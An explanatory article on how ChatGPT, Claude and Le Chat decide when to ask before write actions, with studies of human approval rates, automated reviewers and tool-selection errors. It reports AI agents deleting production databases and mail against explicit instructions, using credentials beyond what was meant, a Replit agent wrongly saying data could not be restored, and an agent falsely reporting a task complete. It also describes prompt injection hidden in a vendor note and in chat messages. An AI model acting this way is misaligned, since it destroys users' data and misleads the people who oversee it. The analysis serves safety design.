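When the model proposes a write action, ChatGPT can run it immediately, show a confirmation prompt or refuse it. In developer mode, the choice depended mainly on one label. In summer 2026, OpenAI introduced four permission levels, and at the default level ChatGPT shows a prompt only if it rates the action as risky enough.

### The developer-mode rule

In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide described a rule that users could apply themselves:

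1. If the server has labelled a tool `readOnlyHint: true`, ChatGPT normally runs it without asking.
2. If the tool lacks that label, ChatGPT treats it as a write and asks first.
3. If the user has told ChatGPT to remember a choice for that tool, ChatGPT applies the choice for the rest of the conversation.

Before approving a call to `create_event`, the user can check the title, start time, duration and attendees in its JSON input.

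ChatGPT can remember a user's approval or refusal of a tool until the user starts a new conversation or reloads the current one. The remembered choice applies whatever the tool's inputs are. If a user approves `create_event` for a dentist's appointment and tells ChatGPT to remember the approval, the model could later use the tool in the same conversation to invite 40 customers to a meeting, and no prompt would appear. OpenAI advises users to save an approval only if they trust the application to make further writes without confirmation.

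The rule is predictable, but it treats all writes alike. Saving a draft and deleting a customer database both trigger a confirmation prompt, so the user has to notice the difference.

### From one rule to four levels

OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper for business customers includes both the old and new approaches to confirming writes. OpenAI states in the chapter on custom servers that write operations "are designed to always require explicit user confirmation". A later chapter lists four settings for administrators, two of which let at least some writes run without confirmation. OpenAI doesn't restrict those settings to reviewed apps, so the two chapters are hard to reconcile.

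By mid-July, the four settings had names in OpenAI's guide for workspace administrators, where they replaced an earlier confirmation control. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, revised in late August, uses new names and covers personal accounts too. OpenAI hasn't published a conversion between the sets of names, so this table matches them by their descriptions and order:

| June whitepaper | Mid-July name | Name since late August |
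|---|---|---|
| Ask before all reads and writes | Always ask | Always ask |
| Ask before writes only | Any changes | Allow read actions |
| Ask before important or potentially sensitive actions | Important actions | Allow low-risk actions |
| Allow broader use, within safety protections | Never ask | Allow all actions |

The July names describe what triggers a prompt, while most of the later ones describe what can run without one. OpenAI's commitment to asking first also became looser. In July, under "Important actions", ChatGPT asked before any action that might have real consequences in an outside service, reveal private data or be hard to reverse, except for some especially risky actions that it might block. Under the later "Allow low-risk actions", higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied".

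The default, "Allow low-risk actions", applies unless a setting for the account, workspace, app or individual connection overrides it. OpenAI still listed the same four levels and default around the third week of November.

The September version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* leaves "Allow all actions" out of the standard workspace-wide menu, although an administrator may be able to choose it for a single app. Similarly, users with personal accounts can't normally remove prompts from every app at once, but may be able to do so for one app or one connected account.

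The new levels also changed what users of custom servers can expect. In late October, OpenAI's help page on these servers said that ChatGPT "may" ask before a write, depending on the app's permissions, the action's context and its potential impact. Under the older developer guide, ChatGPT asked before every write by default. The help page is newer and covers custom servers directly, so it is safer to assume that some writes can run without a prompt at the default level. "Allow read actions" is the closest setting to the old rule.

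These levels apply only to ChatGPT conversations. An organisation can also build Workspace Agents, which are assistants set up for particular jobs. The person who builds an agent decides which actions it can take and when it asks for approval, so an employee used to prompts in ordinary chats may see fewer of them, or none, when using an agent.

### What counts as higher risk

According to OpenAI, an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include:

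- contacting other people, for instance with an email, a comment or an invitation
- creating files or records, and changing or removing existing ones
- adjusting the settings for an account, its security, or who can see and share its contents
- buying something or carrying out another financial transaction
- passing on sensitive details, such as those about a person's health, finances or identity

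Read literally, OpenAI's description of higher-risk actions covers almost every write action. Adding a calendar event creates a record, and every change made through a connector affects another service. But if all writes were higher risk, there would be little reason to offer "Allow low-risk actions" as well as "Allow read actions". Under the low-risk setting, ChatGPT presumably performs some writes without asking, but OpenAI gives no example.

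Its help pages also don't explain how ChatGPT makes this judgement. OpenAI says it evaluates actions against the app's capabilities, the permissions granted by the outside service, workspace policies and safety protections. It doesn't say whether a language model or a fixed list makes the decision, or how much a custom server's annotations count. The reference to context suggests that ChatGPT may treat two calls to the same tool differently. This would help in the `create_event` example, where the dentist's appointment is harmless and the mass invitation isn't, but it would also make prompts harder to predict.

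ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action without asking the user to confirm it. Whether it refuses can depend on which part of the product the person is using, and OpenAI hasn't published a list of the actions it may refuse. Such a refusal may explain why the Business workspace owner's custom server received no write calls and the owner saw only an error about safety checks.

### One calendar at four levels

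Suppose a user has connected a calendar with full rights, the server has labelled its tools accurately, and no administrator has disabled any of them. The user asks ChatGPT to read the week's appointments, add a private event, invite guests from outside the company to a meeting, and delete an old calendar. OpenAI's descriptions lead to these outcomes:

| Permission level | Read appointments | Add a private event | Invite outside guests | Delete a calendar |
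|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions (default) | Probably runs | Unclear | Probably asks | Probably asks |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

ChatGPT may also refuse a request at any level, including "Allow all actions". It is most likely to refuse to delete the calendar, since doing so may destroy years of entries.

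At the default level, ChatGPT probably doesn't ask for approval to read calendar appointments, because most of OpenAI's examples of higher-risk actions are writes. But a calendar can contain medical appointments, and OpenAI doesn't say that every read is low risk. ChatGPT also sometimes asks before using read-only tools.

The private event is the hardest case because it creates a record, which is on OpenAI's list, but nobody else sees it and the user can delete it in seconds. A user could test it, but because context matters, creating one event without a prompt wouldn't guarantee the same result next time. Anyone who wants to be certain can choose "Allow read actions".

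Invitations are on the list, so a prompt is likely. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between inviting a colleague and inviting an outsider, though employers may care most about that difference. Enterprise administrators can use a more exact control, Parameter Constraints, to limit the inputs the model can send. In OpenAI's example, an email tool accepts only recipients at an approved domain. A similar rule on the calendar's `attendees` field would block invitations to outsiders at any permission level, without relying on anyone to read a prompt.

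### How far an approval reaches

A confirmation prompt can offer more than a yes or no to the current call, and some of the choices also apply to later calls:

| Choice | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, or Allow once | The proposed action | This call only |
| Remember the approval (developer mode) | Any call to the same tool | Until the user reloads or leaves the conversation |
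| Allow low-risk actions | The proposed action, and later low-risk actions through the same connected account | Until the user changes the setting |
| Always allow | Supported later actions through an eligible personal account | Until the user changes the setting |

The last two choices are easy to underestimate because someone who just wants to finish adding one event may click "Allow low-risk actions" and change how ChatGPT treats that account in future conversations. The setting applies only to that account, so a person with a work calendar and a private one can keep stricter rules for work. To undo the choice, the user opens the connected account's settings and selects "Default".

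OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, so an employee can't permanently switch off the prompts from a card. An administrator may still be able to set the app to "Allow all actions", and the employee would then see few prompts or none without having chosen this. OpenAI also withholds "Always allow" for connections that are available automatically, without user setup, and for actions that need additional safety review.

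Saved approvals matter more when tasks run unattended. ChatGPT can start a task when a new email or Slack message arrives, or when there is activity on a pull request (a proposed code change on GitHub). The task pauses if an action needs the user's approval, but an action that the app's permissions already allow can run without the user reviewing it first.

OpenAI released the Apple Messages plugin for the ChatGPT desktop app on 20 August 2026. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the text and the recipients before it sends a message. The user can also allow automatic sending to a particular chat. That approval covers only the people in the chat, not the whole account, so permission to text a spouse doesn't extend to an employer.

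But the approved chat also contains messages from other people. If one of those messages includes instructions, the model might follow them and send a reply the user has never seen. OpenAI recommends continuing to approve each message separately in chats that could contain misleading or untrusted instructions, and warns that a saved approval removes the last chance to review a message.

Financial transactions have the strictest rule. By late November, OpenAI required a separate confirmation for every trade or other transaction made through a plugin, even if the user had saved a permission for the app. OpenAI's help page didn't include this rule in late October. The financial provider controls the confirmation, so it doesn't depend on ChatGPT's judgement of risk. OpenAI also tells users to check the provider's receipt, because a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that the transaction went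 through.

### Defaults in Claude and Le Chat

Anthropic's Claude has both settings for individual tools and rules for particular actions. At one point, Anthropic's text described Claude as asking by default before it sent, replied to or forwarded an email in Gmail. A later version limits this default to use "outside Auto mode". On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members can let these actions run without approving each one.

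Anthropic has gone further in Claude Code, its programming tool, where *Auto mode* is now the default on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most of the user's own permission rules still apply before an automated classifier assesses the action. Like ChatGPT's default level, Auto mode replaces some of the user's decisions with automated ones.

Claude's default for calendars is less clear. Anthropic says Claude can create, update and delete events, but mentions approval only for Gmail. Claude may also ask before deleting an event, but users can't assume that it will.

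As of December 2026, Anthropic lets owners on Team and Enterprise plans set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", one at a time or by category, such as all tools that write or delete. Members can't override these limits. On Enterprise plans, a member's role can also have its own limit, and Claude applies the stricter of the two. An owner could let Claude read calendars freely, require approval for new events and block deletion, without the uncertainty of ChatGPT's default level.

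The clearest published default for custom connectors is in Claude Science, a separate Anthropic product, where every tool starts at "Ask each time", including tools that only read. The user can then allow or block individual tools, or skip approvals for the whole connector. This default is stricter than ChatGPT's old developer-mode rule because a server can't avoid the first prompt by labelling its own tool read-only.

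Le Chat, the French company Mistral's assistant, also leaves the decision to the user. Mistral's *MCP Connectors* describes an "Always Allow" switch for each function (Mistral's word for a tool). Mistral recommends starting with manual approval, then turning the switch on for frequently used read functions and leaving it off for writes until the user is confident in how the connector behaves. On a separate help page, Mistral advises using "Allow always" only for servers and tools that the user fully trusts to run unsupervised.

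The switch makes Le Chat easier to predict than ChatGPT at its default level, but if one function handles both private events and invitations, the same setting applies to both. Someone who turns on "Always Allow" to save time on personal appointments then also allows every later invitation, and the permission doesn't end with the conversation, as the remembered choice in developer mode does.

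## Why asking first is the default, and whether the argument holds

In its developer guide, OpenAI gives a short reason for asking before a write: an incorrect one can inadvertently destroy, alter or share data. That explains why writes are risky, but asking first is a good answer to the risk only if five things are true:

1. Models propose wrong write actions often enough to matter.
2. Some of these actions are costly, and nobody can undo them.
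3. The prompt shows enough for a person to spot the error.
4. The person looks.
5. Asking costs less than the errors it prevents.

There is good evidence that models make serious mistakes. The argument for asking first is weaker where it assumes that people will catch those mistakes when they read the prompt. In one test of more than a thousand people, participants approved about six in seven dangerous commands. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a computer, so it applies only partly to chatbot connectors.

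### How models get writes wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The model was a cause in 168 of them. In 76 reports it pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In 50 it understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 it misused a tool, as when an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because `~` is also shorthand for that directory. Some reports fall into more than one group.

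These counts show what goes wrong but not how often, because people rarely post about calls that worked. Measuring the rate requires controlled tests of tool choice, which also count correct calls. Whether a given rate matters also depends on volume. If one write in a thousand is wrong, someone who makes ten a day will see a mistake every few months, while a company whose staff make 5,000 a day will see about five daily.

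### When a wrong write destroys data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose coding agent builds software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced text admitting that it had run unauthorised commands despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

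The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried a rollback and it worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which reproduces a report from the news site The Register. The loss would have become permanent only if Lemkin had believed the agent and not tried the rollback.

The freeze was just an instruction to the model, so no confirmation prompt failed in this case. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way of enforcing the freeze. Fortune (2026) reports that something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence work. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that her inbox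 was so large that the agent had to compact its context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting her mail. Messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she had to run to the computer.

ChatGPT's prompts are more reliable in this respect because the software around the model holds back the call. If the permission settings require a prompt, it will appear even if the model loses track of everything the user said.

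In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where they could tell whether the user had recovered, 40% involved permanent data loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones. Actions taken through connectors can be easier or harder to undo than changes to local files. Many online services keep deleted items in a trash folder, but a sent email usually can't be recalled.

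### What a person can see in the prompt

Suppose a shop employee asks ChatGPT to refund a customer named Dana Reid $40 for a late delivery. Her customer number is C-20417. The model could get the call wrong like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_customer",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "C-20417",
    "amount_usd": 400
  }
}
```

The amount has an extra zero, and an employee who reads the input can catch it. The next call is also wrong:

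```json
{
  "name": "refund_customer",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "C-20471",
    "amount_usd": 40
  }
}
```

This number belongs to another customer, Dale Price. The tool and the amount are right, and the number has the correct format, so an employee who hasn't memorized Dana's number has no reason to refuse. The server will issue the refund and report success.

Reading more carefully wouldn't help, but the developer could make the tool require the customer's name as well as the number. The server could then reject any call where the two don't match. If the model had looked up the wrong customer from the start, the name and number would match, but the employee would see "Dale Price" in the prompt.

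Real calls have the same weakness. In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's post for the hosting company Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the agent's call, which contains the command `volumeDelete` and an identifier that begins `3d2c42fb`. Anyone reviewing the call beforehand could have seen that it would delete a storage volume, but not that the business depended on that volume.

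The identifier can also be a guess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A user who is asked to confirm an action like this could easily approve it because the name looks right.

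Sometimes the error occurs before the step the user is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note tricks the agent into filling a file named `report.csv` with unsummarised invoice data, and the agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

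The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people seeing each kind. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
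| Inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The prompt that shows exact inputs is the closest match to ChatGPT's developer mode, with its JSON view. People who saw that prompt still approved more than four in ten harmful actions. Adding the history reduced harmful approvals, but the prompt took much longer to read. The further reduction from rearranging the facts may be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more.

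The results probably overstate how well prompts work in daily use. Participants knew their job was to judge the actions, and half the actions were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones has less reason to be suspicious.

### Whether the person looks

Concern about people clicking through prompts is older than chatbots. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 work by Böhme and Köpsell on how people tend to accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb if the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. They also cite Akhawe and Felt, who found in 2013 that how well security warnings work depends strongly on their design. The more often people see a warning, the less they respond to it, a process called habituation.

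Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

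The decline fits habituation, though tiredness could also explain it. Even early in a session, five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with its own automated review, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Anthropic reports that outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier engineering post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. Anthropic also says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some things. But a person may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and there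 is less to disagree with in a routine command.

People outside the software industry did better in a simulation described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of 113 participants supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time, and the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet 35.3% of the time. Some may have wanted the call, so an approval wasn't always an oversight, but that is a less likely explanation for the deletions.

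Differences between the two experiments could explain much of the gap. Yan's had only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them concerned something the user hadn't requested. Claude Code's prompts show commands that take technical knowledge to read, and nearly all of those commands are harmless.

An assistant can also misread careless approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not from growing trust. This gives designers of permission systems that use past decisions to adjust future ones a reason not to treat 50 quick approvals as permission to stop asking.

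### What asking costs

In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes keeping a list of software tasks in Notion, a service for notes and project planning. ChatGPT asks for confirmation each time it updates a field such as a task's status or time estimate, and the user approves every request. The user proposes several remedies, including automatic approval for selected databases, a 30-minute allowance for bulk updates, and prompts only for destructive actions.

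The request is reasonable for a status field, which takes seconds to correct. It is less persuasive as evidence that the prompts are useless, because someone who always approves may have missed errors or had none to catch.

Other users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A default that is too tiresome may therefore leave people with less protection than a milder one would.

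Answering each prompt takes little time. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Median times for Hossain and colleagues' more difficult decisions ranged from 16 to 39 seconds. Waiting for approval can delay a task more than reading the prompt does, since the task makes no progress until someone returns to it.

Asking can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks and correct the agents' mistakes. When the agent paused for confirmation at points chosen by calculation, participants finished 13.54% sooner than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the pauses. Checking early keeps a mistake from spoiling later steps. However, one participant in the preliminary interviews said that doing the task themselves would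 be easier than checking every step.

### A rule for when to ask

The costs and benefits of a prompt fit into a short formula with four quantities:

- p is the chance that the call is wrong
- q is the chance that the user catches a wrong call when asked
- L is the loss if a wrong call runs
- c is the cost of asking

Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, a wrong call runs only if the user misses it, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, but the user also pays c. Asking is worthwhile when the saving exceeds the cost:

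**p × q × L > c**

This is a simple form of expected-utility reasoning. Zhou and colleagues explain that Horvitz applied such reasoning to single decisions about when software should step in. Their own model schedules checks across a whole task to minimise time. The formula here uses money instead, so it can include losses that extra time would not repair.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 2% of calls are wrong, the user catches half of those, and each prompt takes ten seconds of an employee's time, worth $0.10.

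| Action | L | p × q × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | $1 | $0.01 | No |
| Email a customer | $50 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Delete the customer database | $20,000 | $200 | Yes |

With these values, the assistant should ask whenever the possible loss exceeds $10. The cost c should also cover legitimate actions that the user refuses by mistake. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate actions, depending on the prompt.

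The calculation so far treats q as fixed, but q may fall as prompts become more frequent. Suppose the employee's assistant saves 90 drafts and sends 10 emails a day. If it asks only before emails, the employee reads carefully and catches half the errors. If it asks before everything, the employee starts clicking through and catches one in ten. These numbers are invented too:

| Policy | q | Loss from wrong drafts | Loss from wrong emails | Cost of asking | Total per day |
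|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | None | $1.80 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $11.80 |
| Ask before emails | 0.5 | $1.80 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $7.80 |
| Ask before everything | 0.1 | $1.62 | $9.00 | $10.00 | $20.62 |

Asking before everything is worse than never asking. Most of the difference is the employee's time, but the extra prompts would do harm even if that time were free. Errors alone cost $10.62 a day when the assistant asks before everything and $6.80 when it asks only before emails, because the prompts for drafts leave the employee less attentive to the prompts for emails.

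Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily restore that attention, however. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is uneven because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that those participants would have refused. Even counting those blocks, the group stopped fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on all 18. Setting the rules may have made participants feel safer than they were, though the study didn't test this.

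The formula can also mislead when q is close to zero. A refund to the wrong customer number may be expensive, but if the employee can't see the error, p × q × L is tiny and a prompt isn't worth the interruption. The refund still shouldn't run unchecked, so something other than a prompt has to reduce p or L.

### Other ways to limit the damage

Being able to undo an action reduces L even if nobody read the prompt. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but volume deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway managed to recover the data. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay.

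Undo can't reverse the leak of a password, and even when an action can be undone, the user has to notice the mistake in time. Where the reports analysed by Zhong and colleagues showed whether users had noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. As the Replit case shows, the user also has to know that undo exists, and the model is an unreliable source for that. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the permission prompt whether an action can be undone, which would help people focus on irreversible actions.

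Drafts and previews delay the write until a person has seen the result. For example, an assistant can save an email as a draft for the user to read and send from the mail program. Zhong and colleagues used a similar principle in YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Until then, the agent can inspect and reverse its own changes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary setup and had the same 99% success rate.

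A single review at the end takes less effort than answering dozens of prompts, and it shows the effect of an action instead of its inputs. A refund preview, for example, could include Dale Price's name. But the reviewer can still skim, and a connector can offer a preview only if the outside service supports drafts or the server's developer has built something equivalent.

Narrower access makes some wrong calls impossible. The agent in the PocketOS case found a stored credential that gave access to the customer's entire Railway account, although Railway also issued credentials limited to a single project. If the credential had been limited to an unrelated project, the same call would have failed. Narrower access can't prevent mistakes within the permitted area, though. An assistant that has to be able to issue refunds can still refund the wrong person, and participants in *Let the Agent Do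 It?* described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than the user wanted.

Automated review replaces the human reader with a classifier. In Claude Code's Auto mode, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage lets most actions through and flags the rest for a slower second stage. In an early evaluation on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

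In the later experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers, more than a thousand people, refused only six that it had allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 943. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, so asking first is no longer the default for those users.

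The classifier may have the same blind spot as the employee in the refund example. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from it so that text planted in them can't influence its decision, so it can't check whether the model copied an identifier from a search result or made it up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI uses automated review for some actions on the user's own computer, and the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, *权限*, warns that this review can make mistakes.

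What happens after the reviewer objects also matters. Claude Code blocks the action and lets the model look for a safer route, but returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In another part of Yan's study, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participants. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but the participants then approved 46.1% of them.

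## When the model picks the wrong tool

In the refund example, the model chose the right tool but gave it the wrong customer number. A model can also go wrong earlier, when it chooses the tool. A wrong-tool call is a call to a tool that exists but doesn't do what the user asked for. The server may still report success, as it did when the model set a private reminder instead of scheduling a meeting.

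Some models pick the wrong tool far more often than others. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested eight models by planting decoy tools among real ones. On an average task, the strongest model sent 1% of its calls to decoys and the weakest sent 38%.

### Wrong, invented, premature and needless calls

One of the test requests that Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, use is "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The calendar has tools to search, read, create, update and delete events. The shortest correct route is to call `search_events`, which returns the appointment's identifier, and then `update_event`, which needs that identifier to change the time. The model could go wrong in any of these ways:

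| Mistake | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calls `create_event` for 4 p.m. | The calendar has two dentist appointments, and the server reports success |
| Invented tool | Calls `reschedule_event`, which the server doesn't offer | The server returns an error and nothing changes |
| Premature call | Calls `update_event` before searching | The call has no identifier, or a made-up one |
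| Needless call | Searches the calendar when the user only wants help wording an apology to the dentist | Nothing changes, but the server receives a query it didn't need |

An invented tool does little harm, because no server can run it. A premature call is riskier, because although the server can reject a call with no identifier, the model may invent an identifier. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a benchmark, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to make up missing inputs instead of asking the user for them. A made-up identifier usually matches nothing, but in a system that numbers its records sequentially, it could easily match someone else's appointment.

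A needless lookup wastes time and may share information. A needless write changes something that nobody asked to change.

### Which tools models confuse

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, sort selection errors into three types:

- **Schema misalignment:** the model invents a plausible tool name. For instance, it might call `get_weather_forecast` when the server's tool is named `get_weather_info`.
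- **Functional confusion:** the model picks a real tool that does a similar job. Asked to send an email notification, it calls `send_sms`, which sends a text message.
- **Context understanding:** the model picks a real tool that has little to do with the request. Asked to delete a user account, it calls `create_user` or `list_products`.

Functional confusion and context understanding errors both lead the model to call the wrong tool. Functional confusion is probably harder for the user to notice, because "Notification sent" would be true of either an email or a text message.

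The researchers suspected that models invent tool names because of their training. A model that has often seen one name for a weather tool may write that name even when the tool list contains a different one. To test this, they renamed the tools but kept the descriptions the same. Their method, PA-Tool, gives the model a tool's description, has it propose a name 32 times, and keeps the proposal that has nearly the same spelling as the most others. For example, `DietTool` became `diet_insights`.

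With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, invented 80.0% fewer tool names on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools. Functional confusion fell by 24.0% and context understanding errors by 18.8%. Poor names therefore cause some wrong-tool calls, but most of those calls remained after the renaming. Another language model sorted the errors into types, so the exact split depends on its judgement.

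The gains were smaller when the model had to complete a whole task. In τ-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations, Llama 3.1 8B completed 11.1% of retail tasks, up from 9.7%. Larger models also gained less. On the RoTBench benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right tool for 74.3% of requests, down from 75.2%. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 79.1% to 82.9% on the same test, and from 72.2% to 84.3% on MetaTool requests that needed more than one tool.

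Three annotators with software experience compared the old and new names of all 199 tools. They preferred the new name in about half of their answers and the old one in about a tenth. The new names also help anyone who has to approve a call, since `ascii_converter` is easier to judge than the original name, `Figlet`.

An assistant can prevent invented names more directly by restricting the model to names on the list. With this constraint, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went from 49.5% to 78.1% correct choices on RoTBench, although results on MetaTool were mixed. The model can still pick the wrong tool. One that would have invented `reschedule_event` might now pick `create_event`, so a call that would have failed harmlessly becomes a wrong-tool call.

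### How larger models do

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 108 long tasks in 32 applications, including Notion, Google Calendar and an online shop, with an average of about 70 tools per task. The leading models of 2025 rarely called tools that didn't exist, but every model made some calls that failed when the server tried to run them.

Even the best model in that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed only 38.6% of the tasks. This score does not measure tool choice, because models also failed by leaving work unfinished. In one failed run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to list a software team's tasks in Notion and entered 91 rows instead of 116. In another, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse the music charts of the 1940s year by year, but it stopped after 1940 and reported that the task was complete.

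Most models succeeded less often in runs that contained a tool error, and the gap was widest for GPT-5. Difficult tasks may cause both the errors and the failures, so the gap doesn't measure how much the errors lowered success rates. For their main results, Li and colleagues connected only servers that were useful for the task, which gave the models an easier choice than they would face with a dozen unrelated connectors switched on.

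The decoy experiment isolates tool choice much better. Anand and Chattaraj built 12 working tools for weather, maths, files, search and databases, and wrote 120 tasks for them. They then made altered copies of the tools, each with one flaw that a careful reader of the definition should avoid. They call these copies canary tools. Other benchmarks, such as MCP-Atlas, also mix similar tools with the right one, but they record only whether the model chose badly. With canaries, the particular wrong choice points to a reason:

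| Flaw in the decoy | A model that fell for it |
|---|---|
| It returns stored data that may be out of date | GPT-4.1 used `find_online` for the latest dollar–yen rate |
| It requires a key that the model doesn't have | Llama 3.1 8B used `get_weather_v2` for the weather in Delhi |
| It claims more power than the task needs | GPT-4.1 used `advanced_convert_units` to convert 5 miles to kilometres |
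| It needs a sign-in that its description leaves out | GPT-4.1 used `private_read_file` to open a local text file |
| It is an old version | Llama 3.1 8B used `news_search_2023` for the latest climate-summit news |
| It covers only one special case | Claude Opus 4.8 used `get_forecast_mumbai` for a five-day forecast for Mumbai |

Each model attempted all the tasks three times, with the tools in a different order each time, which made 360 runs per model. The following results are for runs in which each task came with a chosen selection of decoy types:

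| Model | Average share of calls that went to decoys | Runs with at least one decoy call | Share of those runs in which the model then called a correct tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 11 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4% | 34 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 25 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 41 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 110 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 144 | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 155 | 34% |
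| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 162 | 18% |

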